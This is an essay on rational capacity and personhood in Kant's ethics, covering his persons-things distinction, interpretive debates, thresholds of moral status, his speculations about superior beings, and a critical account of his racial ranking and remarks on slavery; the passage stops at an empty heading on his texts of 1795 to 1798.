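# Rational capacity and who counts as a person in Kantian ethics

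## What Kant means by a person

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) divided beings into persons and things. A person is a being whose rational nature makes it an end in itself, so nobody may treat it merely as a tool. A thing lacks reason and has value only as a means to something else. A rational creature of another species would therefore be a person, and it is an open question whether every human being is one. This distinction determines which beings have moral status, meaning that they matter morally in their own right and others can owe them something. Some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees, as *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Kant's persons have the highest degree, which these philosophers call full moral status.

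Kant did not count animals as persons. In his *Anthropology* (1798), he set persons above "things, such as irrational animals, which we can dispose of as we please". The Harvard philosopher Christine Korsgaard quotes this remark in *Kantian Ethics, Animals, and the Law* (2013), alongside his milder rules against cruelty. Kant thought people owed it to themselves, not to the animals, to follow these rules.

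A farmer might defend keeping sheep for wool and meat on Kant's ground that he can reason and they cannot. But a being whose reason exceeded the farmer's by as much as his exceeds the sheep's might then propose to use him. If a gap in reason entitles him to use the sheep, he needs some ground for denying that an equal gap entitles this being to use him. Whether he has one depends on which capacity Kant's criterion counts as reason, whether a being must use that capacity or only have it, and whether having more of it counts for more.

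### Persons, things and dignity

Kant drew the division in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book in which he looked for the highest principle of morality. The passage is at 4:428, meaning volume 4, page 428 of the Prussian Academy's German edition. Scholars cite Kant by these numbers, and most translations print them in the margin.

Kant is looking here for the ground of a categorical imperative, a command that binds rational beings whatever they happen to want. "Save money if you want a comfortable old age" binds only people who want that comfort, whereas "keep your promises" is supposed to bind everyone. Kant reasons that an unconditional command must be grounded in something of unconditional worth. He rules out the objects people desire, since they would be worthless if nobody desired them, and the desires themselves, because he thinks every rational being would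 rather be free of them. Beings without reason have "only a relative worth as means". That leaves rational beings, whose nature, he writes, "already marks them out as ends in themselves".

From this he draws the Formula of Humanity (4:429), one of several statements he gives of the categorical imperative. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The word "merely" leaves people free to use one another in ordinary exchanges, as when a customer gets bread from a baker who is content with the arrangement. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money on a promise that he knows he will break. The lender could not possibly agree to this treatment, so the borrower's plan leaves no room for the lender's own purposes, and the borrower is treating a person like a thing. The formula also requires people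 to help others pursue their ends, as far as possible.

"Humanity" in the formula means the capacity to set oneself ends through reason, not the human species. A few pages earlier (4:425), Kant warns against deriving the moral law from any peculiarity of human nature. The law must hold for every rational being, and it holds for humans only because they are rational.

Kant calls the worth of persons dignity (4:434–435). Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but dignity is "elevated above all price" and has no equivalent. Things that serve general human needs, such as skill and industry, have a market price. Things that merely please, such as wit and a lively imagination, have an affective price. Fidelity to promises and benevolence from principle have dignity. Kant thus assigns a price, not dignity, to much of what people now call intelligence. A being that surpassed humans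 only in skill and wit would have no more dignity on that account. He traces dignity to autonomy (4:436), the ability of a rational being to give itself the law that it obeys.

### Humanity and personality

For Kant, reason covers at least two abilities, which he distinguishes most clearly in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793). At 6:26 he lists three predispositions (*Anlagen*) in human nature, which are inborn bases from which capacities can develop. The predisposition to animality covers the drives for self-preservation, for sex and the care of offspring, and for company, and it doesn't require reason. The predisposition to humanity does require reason, but uses it to serve motives other than the moral law, as people judge whether they are happy by comparing themselves with others. The predisposition to personality is the capacity to be moved by the moral law itself, which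 Kant describes as respect for the law as "in itself a sufficient incentive of the will".

In a footnote, Kant denies that humanity implies personality. He imagines a being with abundant reason that works out which of its desires are strongest when added together and how best to satisfy them, but never suspects that there is a moral law. He thinks no amount of clever reasoning would have led human beings to the moral law if they did not already find it within themselves.

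A being might set ends and pursue them intelligently yet lack personality. If humanity in the moral sense is enough to make a person, this being is a person and nobody may use it merely as a means, but if a person must have personality, it is a thing.

Kant's formula of humanity requires treating humanity as an end, yet at 4:435 he calls morality the only condition under which a rational being can be an end in itself. Interpreters have divided over this, and *Kant's Menschheit and Its Interpretations* compares two of them. In 1986, Korsgaard took the formula to protect a "general capacity for choosing, desiring, or valuing ends". In 2008, the Kant scholar Allen Wood described the beings in question as capable of instrumental and prudential reason and "above all of moral reason". Richard Dean's condition is stricter than either. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *The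 Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory* holds that the capacity for choice deserves respect only when it is part of a good will.

Dean's reading seems to allow wrongdoers to be used as things, which Kant plainly did not want. One way to avoid this result is to point out, as Korsgaard (2021) does in *Valuing Our Humanity*, that for Kant nobody can be certain of anyone's deepest moral disposition (4:407), so nobody may treat apparently bad people as mere means. For most purposes, the dispute between the humanity and personality readings also need not be settled. Kant credits human beings with all three predispositions, so an ordinary adult qualifies on either reading. The choice matters for other kinds of reasoners, which might have one capacity without the other.

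### Korsgaard's argument from choosing

To explain why rational nature is an end in itself, Kant says at 4:429 that each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence in this way and that every other rational being does so on the same ground. He calls the second claim a postulate and leaves its defence to the last part of the book. Korsgaard (2012), *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, gives a version of her influential reconstruction of this reasoning.

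1. A rational being is aware of the grounds on which it is tempted to act. It cannot choose an end without endorsing those grounds, which amounts to taking the end to be good.
2. To call an end good is to say that every rational being has some reason to promote it, though other reasons may outweigh that one.
3. Most ends come from inclination, and the objects of inclination are not good just as such. They are at most good for whoever wants them.
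4. People pursue these ends anyway, and expect others to lend a little help or at least to keep out of the way. They treat what is good for them as good absolutely.
5. They do so because they take themselves to matter. In choosing, each of them claims the standing of an end in itself.
6. Every other rational being makes the same claim on the same ground, so the standing belongs to all of them.

Suppose a woman starts learning the cello at fifty. There doesn't need to be another amateur cellist, but she practises anyway and expects her neighbour to put up with an hour of scales, although he has no interest in the instrument. She is assuming that her caring about the cello gives him some reason to be patient, and she could hardly assume this if she thought she herself didn't matter.

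Readers have objected at two points. Some do not see why the condition of all value must itself be valuable. Oxygen, for example, is a condition of every concert, but nobody admires it for that. Korsgaard replied in 2021 that she no longer needs that general thesis, because valuing a person largely consists in conferring value on the things that person chooses or cares about. Someone who treats her own projects as worth pursuing only because they are hers is already valuing herself. This seems right as far as it goes, and it closes the gap at step 5.

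The other doubt, which is harder to answer, is that the argument may show only that I value my own power of choice. Consistency requires the cellist to admit that her neighbour values his power of choice just as she values hers, but it does not obviously require her to value his. Korsgaard concedes in a footnote to the 2012 paper that the reasoning assumes reasons to be "public", meaning that if a consideration really is a reason for one rational being, it has force for all of them. She defends the assumption in other books, and says that she is writing here mainly for people who already accept that human beings have claims on one another. The argument relies on this assumption as early as step 2, where an end that is good for someone gives everyone a reason to take it into account. An agent who rejected the assumption there could stop without self-contradiction and would never reach the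 conclusion. So the reconstruction is better at explaining a standing that people already grant each other than at showing that someone who grants it to nobody else must do so.

Scholars also dispute whether Korsgaard's argument is Kant's. In *Value without regress*, Timmermann (2006) reads 4:428 as a survey of candidates for the role of an objective end, not as a step back from ends to their condition, and denies that Kant makes persons special because they confer value on what they choose. If Timmermann is right, Korsgaard's argument cannot rely on Kant's authority, but this does little to weaken the argument itself.

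Korsgaard draws a further distinction that bears directly on the farmer. She thinks Kant wavered between treating rationality as a valuable property and treating it as the basis of a standing, that of a fellow lawmaker in the realm of ends, his term for a community of rational beings under laws they give themselves. She prefers the second idea. A valuable property would not explain why anyone should respect a person's choices, since people might guard and cherish a prince like a jewel and never let him do anything he chose. It is also natural to suppose that more of a valuable property is worth more. A standing is more like a vote, because every citizen who qualifies has one, however well informed.

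### Capacity, exercise, degree and kind

A criterion of reason might require the capacity to reason or, more strictly, its exercise. A sleeping adult has the capacity but is not exercising it, so she would not count as a person under the stricter criterion. Kant's wording favours capacity, since he ascribes dignity to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality" (Groundwork 4:435).

Capacities also vary in degree. *The problem of the Kantian line* divides the capacity for rationality into self-control, an understanding of one's options, values to start from, instrumental reasoning and the imagination to foresee consequences. People differ in all of these. Korsgaard points out in the 2012 paper that rationality is the ability to reflect on one's reasons and judge whether they are good ones, which is not the same as intelligence. This narrows what is to be measured, but people still differ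 in this ability.

A human being who will never be able to reason still belongs to a species whose members normally can. *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes accounts that base moral status on a being's own attributes from accounts that base it on membership of the human species. Kant usually seems to base it on individual attributes, because he calls rational beings persons. But he also describes the three predispositions as bound up with the very possibility of human nature, and says that a human being can misuse some of them but cannot root out any (6:28). A defender of the membership view could use this passage as support.

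Of these distinctions, degree decides the farmer's case, and the standard way to handle it comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), Rawls asks how natural capacities could ground equality when people don't have them equally. His answer is a range property, which everything within a certain range has equally even though the underlying feature varies. For example, a point near the centre of a circle and a point just short of its edge are equally inside the circle.

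Rawls applies this to two capacities, one for a conception of one's own good and one for a sense of justice. Anyone who has both to a minimum degree is owed equal justice. Above that minimum, a finer sense of justice is "a natural asset like any other ability". It may qualify someone for a judgeship and its proper benefits, but not for a larger share of basic liberty. He adds that the capacity need not yet have developed, and he leaves open whether beings without it might also have claims of justice.

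A capacity threshold is a level of some mental capacity at or above which a being has full moral status. The alternative is a sliding scale, on which status rises with capacity and never levels off. On a sliding scale the farmer has no defence, since whatever places him above the sheep also places the newcomer above him. With a threshold he may have one, because if he meets it, he has the same full status as the newcomer, however much greater the newcomer's capacity is. Kant's account of dignity fits a threshold much better than a scale, since a worth that is beyond comparison has no degrees, and he says that duty applies to every member of the realm of ends "in equal measure" (4:434).

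A threshold needs defending, however, and Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, doubts that anyone has managed it. If having some reason gives a being worth, it is hard to see why having more reason should not give it more worth. Kirby calls this thought the "pressure of reason", a name borrowed from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A range property does not answer this objection by itself, because the range does not explain why the cut-off should not be slightly higher or lower. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* likewise argues that theories of moral status in general must justify both the property they pick and the amount of it they require.

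Rawls thinks a sliding scale appeals to people because they tacitly assume a theory that tells them to maximize something, such as satisfaction, so that differences in capacity matter because they affect the total. His own theory does not maximize anything of this kind. His explanation accounts for some of the scale's appeal, but it does not settle where the threshold should be. A being far more capable than the farmer could accept everything Rawls says about range properties and still set the threshold too high for any human to meet.

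The farmer therefore needs a reason to draw the line below himself and above the sheep. The obvious Kantian candidate is the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a good reason to act. A creature either can do this or cannot, so the line does not look arbitrary. Kirby considers a proposal of this kind from the philosopher Thomas Christiano and grants that it marks a real boundary. The objection is that the ability to reflect also varies in degree among creatures that have it, so we still need to explain why having more of it should not count for more.

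## Minds above the human level in Kant's writings, 1755 to 1798

Kant wrote about superior reasoners thirty years before the *Groundwork*. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), he tried to explain how the solar system could have formed from scattered matter by mechanical laws alone, and in Part Three he compared the inhabitants of its planets. He believed that most planets had inhabitants or would one day have them, and that their minds were better the farther they lived from the sun. He had not yet worked out his account of persons or separated mental power from moral worth.

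### The planetary ranking of 1755

Kant starts from the mind's dependence on the body. He holds that all human ideas come from impressions the body receives, and that the mind needs the body again to repeat and combine them. He thinks this is why understanding matures as the body grows and weakens in old age. If the body is made of coarse matter, with stiff fibres and sluggish fluids, thinking will be slow and confused.

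Kant next argues that creatures far from the sun must consist of lighter and more elastic material than creatures nearer to it, because there is little heat there to set their bodies in motion. An inhabitant of Earth could not survive on Venus, where his fluids would scatter and dry up, and an inhabitant of Venus would freeze on Earth. Kant adds that, by Newton's calculations, planets farther from the sun also consist of lighter matter. Because he thinks finer matter hinders the mind less, he concludes that quickness of thought, clarity of ideas and the ability to combine ideas increase with distance from the sun.

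Kant thought the length of Jupiter's day supported his view that planets farther from the sun have more capable inhabitants. Jupiter turns once in ten hours, which leaves five hours of daylight, barely enough for a human being to get up, dress and eat. Kant inferred that Jupiter's inhabitants, if it has any, get at least as much done in five hours as humans do in twelve. He also expected them to live longer, because he attributed ageing to coarse matter and thought their bodies were made of finer matter. He considered this ranking of the planets' inhabitants close to certain, although it rested on analogy, and astronomers have since found no inhabitants on the other planets.

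Kant uses Isaac Newton to show how widely intelligence might vary between planets (1:359–360). He supposes that the inhabitants of Venus and Mercury are so dull that among them "a Greenlander or a Hottentot would be a Newton", while those of Jupiter and Saturn would admire Newton as people admire an ape. He took the ape comparison from the English poet Alexander Pope. "Hottentot" was a European name for the Khoikhoi of southern Africa, and Andreansky (2024), in *Kant, Extraterrestrials, Evolution and Racial Theory*, finds the same kind of hierarchy in Kant's treatment of human races.

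In Kant's 1755 account, moral quality rises with intelligence. He compares human reason to moments of sunshine between thick clouds, because the passions keep overpowering it. On the outer planets, insight is clear enough to govern the senses. Kant then suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the inhabitants of the outer planets may be too wise to sin, and those of the inner planets too firmly tied to matter to be responsible for their actions. That would leave Earth, and perhaps Mars, in the dangerous middle, where sin is possible. Kant later defined a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him, and a thing as something to which nothing can be imputed (*Metaphysics of Morals*, 6:223). By that definition, if the speculation were right, the creatures of Mercury would be things because of their distance from the sun.

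Kant gives the higher beings no authority over the lower. He retells a satire about lice on a beggar's head, who think their home is an immense globe and they are the masterpiece of creation until one of them discovers a nobleman's head. Human beings, he says, make the same mistake when they suppose that nature exists for their sake. In his view, nature leaves excellent and contemptible creatures alike to its general laws. This argument humbles human beings without protecting them, since Kant had not yet given a reason why the more intelligent inhabitants of Saturn should not keep humans in cages.

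### The sheep and the higher beings

In *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786), Kant retells the opening of Genesis as a story about the awakening of reason. He called the essay a "mere pleasure trip" (8:109). In *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason*, Lenczewska takes it more seriously. She reads it as describing one way reason might have emerged, which is useful for understanding what reason is even if events went differently.

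In Kant's account, reason develops in four steps. The first human beings try a fruit that instinct did not lead them to, then learn to heighten sexual desire by covering themselves, then begin to worry about the future. At the fourth step (8:114), the human being grasps that he is the end of nature and that nothing else living on earth can rival him in this. He tells the sheep that nature gave it its fleece for his use and not for its own, then takes the fleece and wears it. From then on he regards animals as "means and instruments to be used at will", in the translation quoted by Hordijk (2019) in *When Animals Speak*.

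According to Kant, this thought also contains, though obscurely, its opposite, that the human being may not say the same to any other human being. The human being has entered into "an equality with all rational beings, of whatever rank they might be". Kant cites Genesis 3:22, in which God says that man has become like one of us, so he means to include heavenly beings as well as other humans. He adds that the equality holds even with higher beings who surpass humans beyond all comparison in natural gifts, and that none of them has a right to deal with a human being just as it pleases.

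Korsgaard stresses that Kant puts the two discoveries in a single moment. Both rest on the same criterion. The sheep does not meet it, so the human being may use the sheep. The human being and the higher being both meet it, and the higher being gains nothing by exceeding it.

The two equalities in the passage differ, however. Human beings are equal participants in the gifts of nature, which suggests that each may take a share of what the earth provides. Their equality with higher beings lies in the claim to be an end, to be esteemed as one by everyone, and to be used by nobody merely as a means. Kant does not say that higher beings must share these gifts with humans. The *Groundwork* requires rational beings to further one another's ends as far as they can, so a higher being would owe humans more than leaving them alone, but how much more is unclear.

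The speech to the sheep is also hard to reconcile with the satire of 1755, because a man who says that nature made the fleece for him is reasoning like the louse. Kant has a partial defence, since by 1786 he thinks the human being's special place comes from moral capacity and not from any special provision in nature for human comfort. But that defence shows only that the sheep is not an end in itself, and so is not wronged by being used. It does not show that nature grew the wool for anyone. The protection against higher beings does not need this stronger claim, and the passage would be better without it.

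Hordijk's criticism is more radical. In Kant's story the human being discovers morality by subjugating an animal, and Hordijk concludes that excluding animals makes this kind of morality possible. This is true of the order in which Kant's first human being becomes aware of things, but doubtful as a claim about what the equality of rational beings depends on. Someone could consistently hold that no rational being may use another merely as a means and that nobody may use sheep that way either. If Kant had left the sheep out, humans would have the same protection against higher beings.

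### Argument or assertion

Kant says humans are equal to higher beings because they can claim to be ends, not because they have reason as a tool for satisfying their inclinations. The order of his story supports this. By the end of the third step, humans can compare foods, manipulate desires and plan for the winter, but they become anyone's equal only at the fourth. Lenczewska identifies the choice of the fruit with prudential reasoning, which serves one's own happiness, and finds a first moral awareness at the fourth step.

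Kant argues in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that reason does not raise human beings above animals in worth if it only does for them what instinct does for animals (5:61). He had already treated cleverness in getting what one wants as a poor basis for ranking human beings above animals in 1755, when he complained that people spend excellent abilities on pursuits that other creatures manage more reliably with far less ability.

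Justifying the use of sheep by the farmer's greater ability to plan is also dangerous for him, since he must then give way to any being that plans better than he does. If he says instead that he may use the sheep because it makes no claim to be an end, he concedes nothing to the higher being, because he does make that claim. This argument seems consistent, and it gives the farmer a good reason to prefer Kant's ground to planning ability.

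A higher being can grant that humans claim to be ends and still reject the claim, since claiming something does not make one entitled to it. It might say that a valid claim requires some ability that humans lack. To answer, Kant would have to return to the reasoning at 4:429, and a being bent on using humans would dispute its assumption that reasons are public. At 8:114 Kant applies the conclusion of the *Groundwork* (1785) to higher beings without defending it again. He argues against basing rank on cleverness but only asserts that the human claim is valid.

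On Kant's account, the claim requires surprisingly little reason. The first human beings enter into this equality with only an obscure thought of it, which Kant describes as a distant preparation for the restrictions that reason would later place on the will. Lenczewska infers that they had some crude capacity for moral thinking, although it would take many generations to develop properly. So on Kant's terms a higher being could not exclude present-day humans for reasoning badly about morality, because the first couple presumably reasoned worse and still qualified. This is a reason not to set the threshold just above the human level, at least if the threshold is meant to measure the capacity for morality.

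### The holy will

Kant also denies that there is a higher law that permits higher beings to use humans. His test case is the most perfect being possible, one with what he calls a holy will.

Kant describes a holy will in the *Groundwork* (4:414), and his main example is the will of God. A holy will has no inclinations that could lead it away from the moral law, so it already wants what the law requires. A human being who receives too much change in a shop may want to keep it, and therefore meets the law as a command: he ought to give it back. A holy will would return the money without any "ought", although the law has the same content for both.

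For Kant, moral perfection cannot give a being permissions that humans lack. If the moral law forbids treating rational beings merely as means, a holy will never treats them that way. Kant draws this consequence in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he says that nobody, not even God, may use a human being merely as a means (5:131). Some recent philosophers have proposed a moral status above that of persons. In Kant's scheme, even the being best qualified for that status would have no more right to use humans than other humans have.

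The concept of a holy will also changes the position of the beings from Saturn. In 1755 Kant thought that a refined body might lift a creature above sin altogether. By 1788 he holds that no rational being in the world of the senses is capable of holiness at any moment of its existence (5:122). However quick, long-lived and refined in body the Saturnians might be, they would still have needs and inclinations, so the moral law would be a command for them and they would have duties, as humans do.

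Kant says that a superior being would have no right to use humans at its pleasure, but it could still have the power and the wish to do so. His guarantee against such use covers only a being with a perfect will. The beings he discusses in 1786 are superior in natural gifts, and he holds that a gift such as intelligence can serve a bad will as readily as a good one.

### Rational beings who think aloud

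Kant remained interested in the inhabitants of other planets but became less confident in his claims about them. Herrero Olivera (2021) traces the problem of other rational beings from the book of 1755 through the *Groundwork* to the *Anthropology* of 1798. In a footnote to *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), Kant says that we do not know what the inhabitants of other planets are like. He suggests that each individual there may fulfil its vocation within a single lifetime, while among humans only the species can hope to do so (8:23).

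In the *Anthropology*, Kant's ignorance of other rational beings becomes a difficulty for the study of humans. To say what is distinctive about humans as rational beings, one would have to compare them with a second rational species, and experience supplies none (7:321). Kant therefore calls the problem insoluble, but continues his study anyway. Clark (2026), in *Kant's Aliens*, suspects that Kant deliberately included this obstacle so that the book would work around it. Either way, the admission undermines his earlier placement of humans in the middle of a ranking of rational beings, since that also requires other species for comparison.

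Near the end of the *Anthropology* (7:332), Kant imagines rational beings on another planet who can think only aloud, whether awake or dreaming, alone or in company. He cannot see how they could live together in peace or respect one another unless they were as pure as angels. Humans get along partly because they keep some thoughts to themselves, a habit he says leads by degrees from pretence to deception and lying.

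These beings, who think aloud, are different from humans but not above them. Kant calls them rational, and nothing in his description denies them the capacity for morality, so by his criterion they are persons and owe each other the treatment due to ends. The respect he expects them to lose must therefore be the good opinion that people form of each other when they don't hear everything the other thinks. If being a person depended on that opinion, these beings would stop being persons once they heard each other's thoughts.

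The example also raises a problem for one defence of wrongdoers. Dean reads Kant as tying the status of an end in itself to a good will, so bad people keep their protection only because nobody can be sure who has a good will. A higher being that could hear human thoughts would know much more about this than other humans do. It still might not know enough, since Kant holds that people cannot be sure of their own deepest motives (4:407), and a man who deceives himself would deceive anyone listening to his thoughts. But protection that depends on the ignorance of others weakens as they become more perceptive. The reading on which the capacity for morality is enough avoids this problem, because a being that heard a person's every selfish thought would also hear the person considering whether to act on it.

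## Kant's ranking of races by capacity, 1764 to 1798

Kant ranked human races as well as the imagined inhabitants of other planets. For about thirty years, including when he wrote the *Groundwork*, he taught and sometimes published the view that races differ in their capacity to think and to direct their own lives, with white people at the top. He accepted slavery and European rule over other continents on the basis of these supposed differences, though in the 1790s he condemned the colonial powers' conduct.

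The evidence for these views varies in quality. Kant published some of the remarks and wrote others in private notes for his lectures, but many survive only in student notebooks. He gave his course on physical geography about forty-eight times from 1756 on, according to the editors of Kant's *Of the different races of human beings*, and he added a yearly course on anthropology in 1772. Mensch points out in *Kant and Forster on the Unity of Mankind* that the notebooks are not word-for-word records, though they do preserve what students took from the lectures. On the ranking of races, the notebooks agree with each other, with Kant's notes and with an essay he published, so it is hard to attribute the ranking to the students.

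### The remarks of 1764

The last part of *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* (1764), a popular book on taste and character, surveys the peoples of the world. Kant repeats David Hume's challenge to name a single Black person who has shown talent (2:253). He concludes that Black and white people seem to differ as much in their mental capacities as in their colour.

Two pages later Kant retells a missionary's story about an African carpenter who had mocked white men for giving way to their wives and then complaining about them. Kant grants that there might be something in this, but then dismisses it because the man was black from head to foot, "a distinct proof that what he said was stupid".

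In the same pages, which Theories of Race's *Immanuel Kant* reprints in English, Kant warmly praises the Indigenous peoples of North America. He calls them honest and proud, with a keen sense of the worth of freedom. He imagines a lawgiver founding a Spartan republic among the Six Nations, and reports that in Canada women help decide on war and peace. By the late 1770s he was telling students that Indigenous Americans were the lowest of the races and could not be educated. He lived in Königsberg and knew these peoples only from others' reports, so his change of view presumably came from his reading and his new theory of race.

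### One species, four races

Kant first set out that theory in 1775, in an essay announcing his geography course, and expanded it in 1777. Bowersox's *Kant on the different human races (1777)* presents the longer version in English. Kant begins with the French naturalist Buffon's rule that animals that produce fertile young together belong to one species, however different they look. All human beings can have fertile children together, so they are one species. Kant thinks they also share their ancestors, because a separate creation for each people would multiply causes needlessly.

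Kant defines a race as a branch of the human family whose features persist through many generations and after migration, and always blend with those of another branch when members of the two have children together. He says the child of a Black and a white parent always has an intermediate colour, whereas a blond man and a dark-haired woman may have a plainly blond child. He therefore counts Black and white people as two races, but blond and dark-haired people as members of the same one. Kant settles on four races, but his list changes. He first lists white people, Black people, "Huns" (Mongols) and Hindus, and treats Indigenous Americans as an offshoot of the Huns. In the summary he added to the essay, he counts Indigenous Americans as a race and leaves out the Huns.

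To explain how one family became several races, Kant supposed that the first human beings carried inborn "germs" (*Keime*) and predispositions for every climate. A germ can develop into a particular part of the body, and a predisposition governs the size or proportion of the parts. He thought that birds, for example, carry a germ for an extra layer of feathers, which grows only in cold places. In his account, when a group stayed in one region for many generations, the region's air and sun brought out the germs that suited it and held back the others. Climate only triggered this development, since Kant denied that anything foreign could enter an animal's reproductive power.

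Kant held that once a race has taken root, the germs it has developed stifle the rest, and no later change of climate can turn it into another race. He used this to explain why tropical America had no native Black population. He thought the ancestors of its peoples had already adapted to the cold of northeast Asia, so the heat further south came too late to make them Black.

Kant's theory of skin colour does not by itself rank races. He made it support a ranking by treating certain mental traits as effects of climate too. In the 1777 essay he writes that the hot, humid regions of Africa supply their inhabitants so amply that they become lazy, and that long residence in the cold left Indigenous Americans with only a "half-extinguished" vital energy. In 1788 he says outright that a weak drive to activity has become interwoven with Black people's other natural predispositions and, like their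 skin colour, does not disappear in a colder country. If he were right, neither schooling nor emancipation could remove the deficit, and children would inherit it.

Kant's *Determination of the concept of a human race* (1785), published in the same year as the *Groundwork*, contains no ranking of races by capacity. Kant says there that skin colour is the only feature that races always pass on, and that properties belonging to the human species as such are common to everyone and irrelevant to race. In *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race*, Kleingeld (2007) warns against inferring that he had given up the ranking. Kant had earlier told an editor that he could attach a "moral characterization" of the races for readers bored by the physical part. He regarded the two parts as separable, so omitting the moral part from the essay does not mean that he had stopped believing it.

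Kant's 1785 essay exposes a difficulty in his position. If the predispositions to humanity and personality belong to the species, as he later says in the *Religion*, then on his own theory no climate can have removed them from one branch of it. He could reply that a predisposition may be present but never develop. According to Lu-Adler's *Kant and slavery* (2022), he believed roughly this. He attributed the same germs for perfection to all races, but thought that only white people had the drives and talents to develop them fully.

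Johann Daniel Metzger, a professor of medicine at Kant's own university, attacked Kant's claim that racial differences are permanent. He argued that accidental causes can produce new heritable changes at any point in human history, and that any heritable feature can disappear. Metzger drew up a crude ranking of races himself. But if he was right about heredity, the deficits Kant alleged need not be permanent, even if they were real.

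### The capacities Kant denied

Kant's fullest list of races is in a private note, Reflexion 1520 (15:877–878), which he wrote in the 1780s for his anthropology lectures. In it, he assigns each race a character and states how far he thought it could develop. McNulty (2025) translates much of the note in *Race, Culture, and the Horizons of Agency*.

| Group | What Kant allowed them | What Kant denied them |
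|---|---|---|
| Indigenous Americans | A love of freedom, which he dismissed as lazy independence | Any culture; nearly all affect and passion; the ability to govern themselves |
| Black people | Liveliness, strong feeling and a "culture of servants" | The culture of free people; the ability to lead or govern themselves |
| People of India ("Hindus") | Self-control and skill in the arts | Abstract concepts and science; the ability to serve as magistrates; genuine freedom |
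| White people | All talents, incentives and predispositions to culture; the ability to obey and to rule | Nothing |

Kant also speculates in this note that all races except the white one will die out. Kleingeld (2024), in *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship*, finds the ranking repeated in student notes from his anthropology courses of 1777–78, 1781–82, 1790–91, 1791–92 and 1793–94. The last of these courses ended about a year before Kant wrote *Toward Perpetual Peace*.

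"Culture" is the term in the table whose meaning is least obvious. Kleingeld suggested in 2007 that Kant might mean agriculture, or development in general, when he says that Indigenous Americans are incapable of it. McNulty replies that Kant cannot mean agriculture when he speaks of a "culture of servants" or a "culture of art", which seems right. McNulty points to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), where Kant defines culture as the production in a rational being of an aptitude for any ends in general (5:431). Culture in this sense includes skill in reaching ends and discipline, which frees the will from the pull of desire enough to set ends.

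On McNulty's reading, Kant comes very close to denying these people humanity in the moral sense, the capacity to set oneself ends through reason. Whether this amounts to denying that they are persons is disputed. His denials certainly concern more than cleverness, because Kant connects the ability to lead oneself with freedom and thought that people who lacked it needed someone else to lead them.

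### Forster's objection and the footnote of 1788

Georg Forster (1754–1794) had sailed around the world on James Cook's second voyage and had met many of the peoples whom Kant knew from books. In late 1786 he published a critique of Kant's theory of race in the *Teutscher Merkur*, a literary journal. He complained that Kant bent the facts to fit his theory. He also asked why nature would equip the first humans for every climate but leave later migrants unable to adapt.

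Forster ended by discussing slavery. Kant insisted that all races descend from the same ancestors, while Forster took seriously the possibility that they had separate origins. Defenders of common descent could say that their view at least made Black people the brothers of white people. Forster asked whether this thought had ever made a slave driver lower his whip.

This is an awkward question for anyone who hopes that belonging to the human species will protect people. Kant could have answered it, since he had written a year earlier that nobody may use a human being merely as a means. But he did not do so in his reply, *On the use of teleological principles in philosophy*, which the same journal printed in January and February 1788. He answered the point about migration by saying that nature deliberately discourages people from leaving the climate they are fitted for, especially a warm one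 for a cold one. Kleingeld observes that this is circular, because it says that the purpose of being unfit for migration is to prevent migration.

Kant then adds that the unfitness is mental as well as physical. He claims that Black people and Roma, whom he took to be Indians, have never produced settled farmers or manual workers after moving north. In a footnote (8:174n) he approvingly cites the claim that freed Black slaves all became tramps. He explains this by distinguishing the ability to work from an immediate drive to activity, which he says Black people lack. On this view, they can work, but only if somebody makes them. Later (8:176) he places Indigenous Americans lower still, as too weak for hard labour and "incapable of any culture".

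The statement about freed slaves came from James Tobin, a merchant who was defending slavery in a public quarrel with the abolitionist clergyman James Ramsay. Lu-Adler has traced Kant's source to a German collection of 1786 that contained shortened versions of both men's tracts, so Kant had the abolitionist case available and chose to rely on Tobin's. He does not consider that freed people might have had good reasons to avoid the kind of labour their owners had forced on them. Quobna Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved, published a detailed reply to Tobin's arguments in 1787, and his book was the sort of evidence Hume had asked for in his challenge.

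### From incapacity to slavery and colonial rule

Kant writes in Reflexion 1520 that Americans and Black people cannot govern themselves and "thus" serve only as slaves (15:878). Kleingeld quotes student notes from Kant's geography lectures in which he says which African peoples are most desirable as slaves, and that one gets them by force (26:1080). He also says there that India would be happier under a European sovereign (26:1058). He was vaguer in print. In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784) he remarks that Europe will probably one day give laws to all the other continents (8:29), which could be a prediction or an endorsement.

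In geography notes from 1792, Kant puts the number of enslaved people at 350,000 in the French part of Saint-Domingue and 200,000 on Jamaica, and calls such numbers the proper measure of a Caribbean sugar island's wealth. He says that neither Europeans nor the original inhabitants can stand the work, and that "only Negroes were created for it". The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue had begun the Haitian Revolution the year before, which should have cast doubt on the claim that Black people could not lead themselves.

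The remark also contradicts Kant's 1786 essay, in which the human being tells the sheep that nature gave it its skin for his use, but may not say such a thing to any fellow human. In the lecture Kant says nearly the same thing about Black people. His biology of race does not explain why he treats them differently, since it places them in the same species as their owners. He needed the further claim that they could not direct their own lives. Even that would not justify slavery, because a person who needs guidance might need a guardian or a teacher, but this does not entitle anyone to work him to death for profit.

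Lu-Adler doubts that Kant ever declared slavery morally permissible. She thinks he saw it mainly as a stage in human history and was indifferent to it as a moral problem. She can cite other notes from 1792, in which he calls the slave trade morally objectionable but adds that it would have happened even without the Europeans. Kleingeld reads the lectures as endorsing slavery. On either reading, Kant used the alleged incapacities to make slavery look suitable for the people enslaved.

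### The texts of 1795 to 1798

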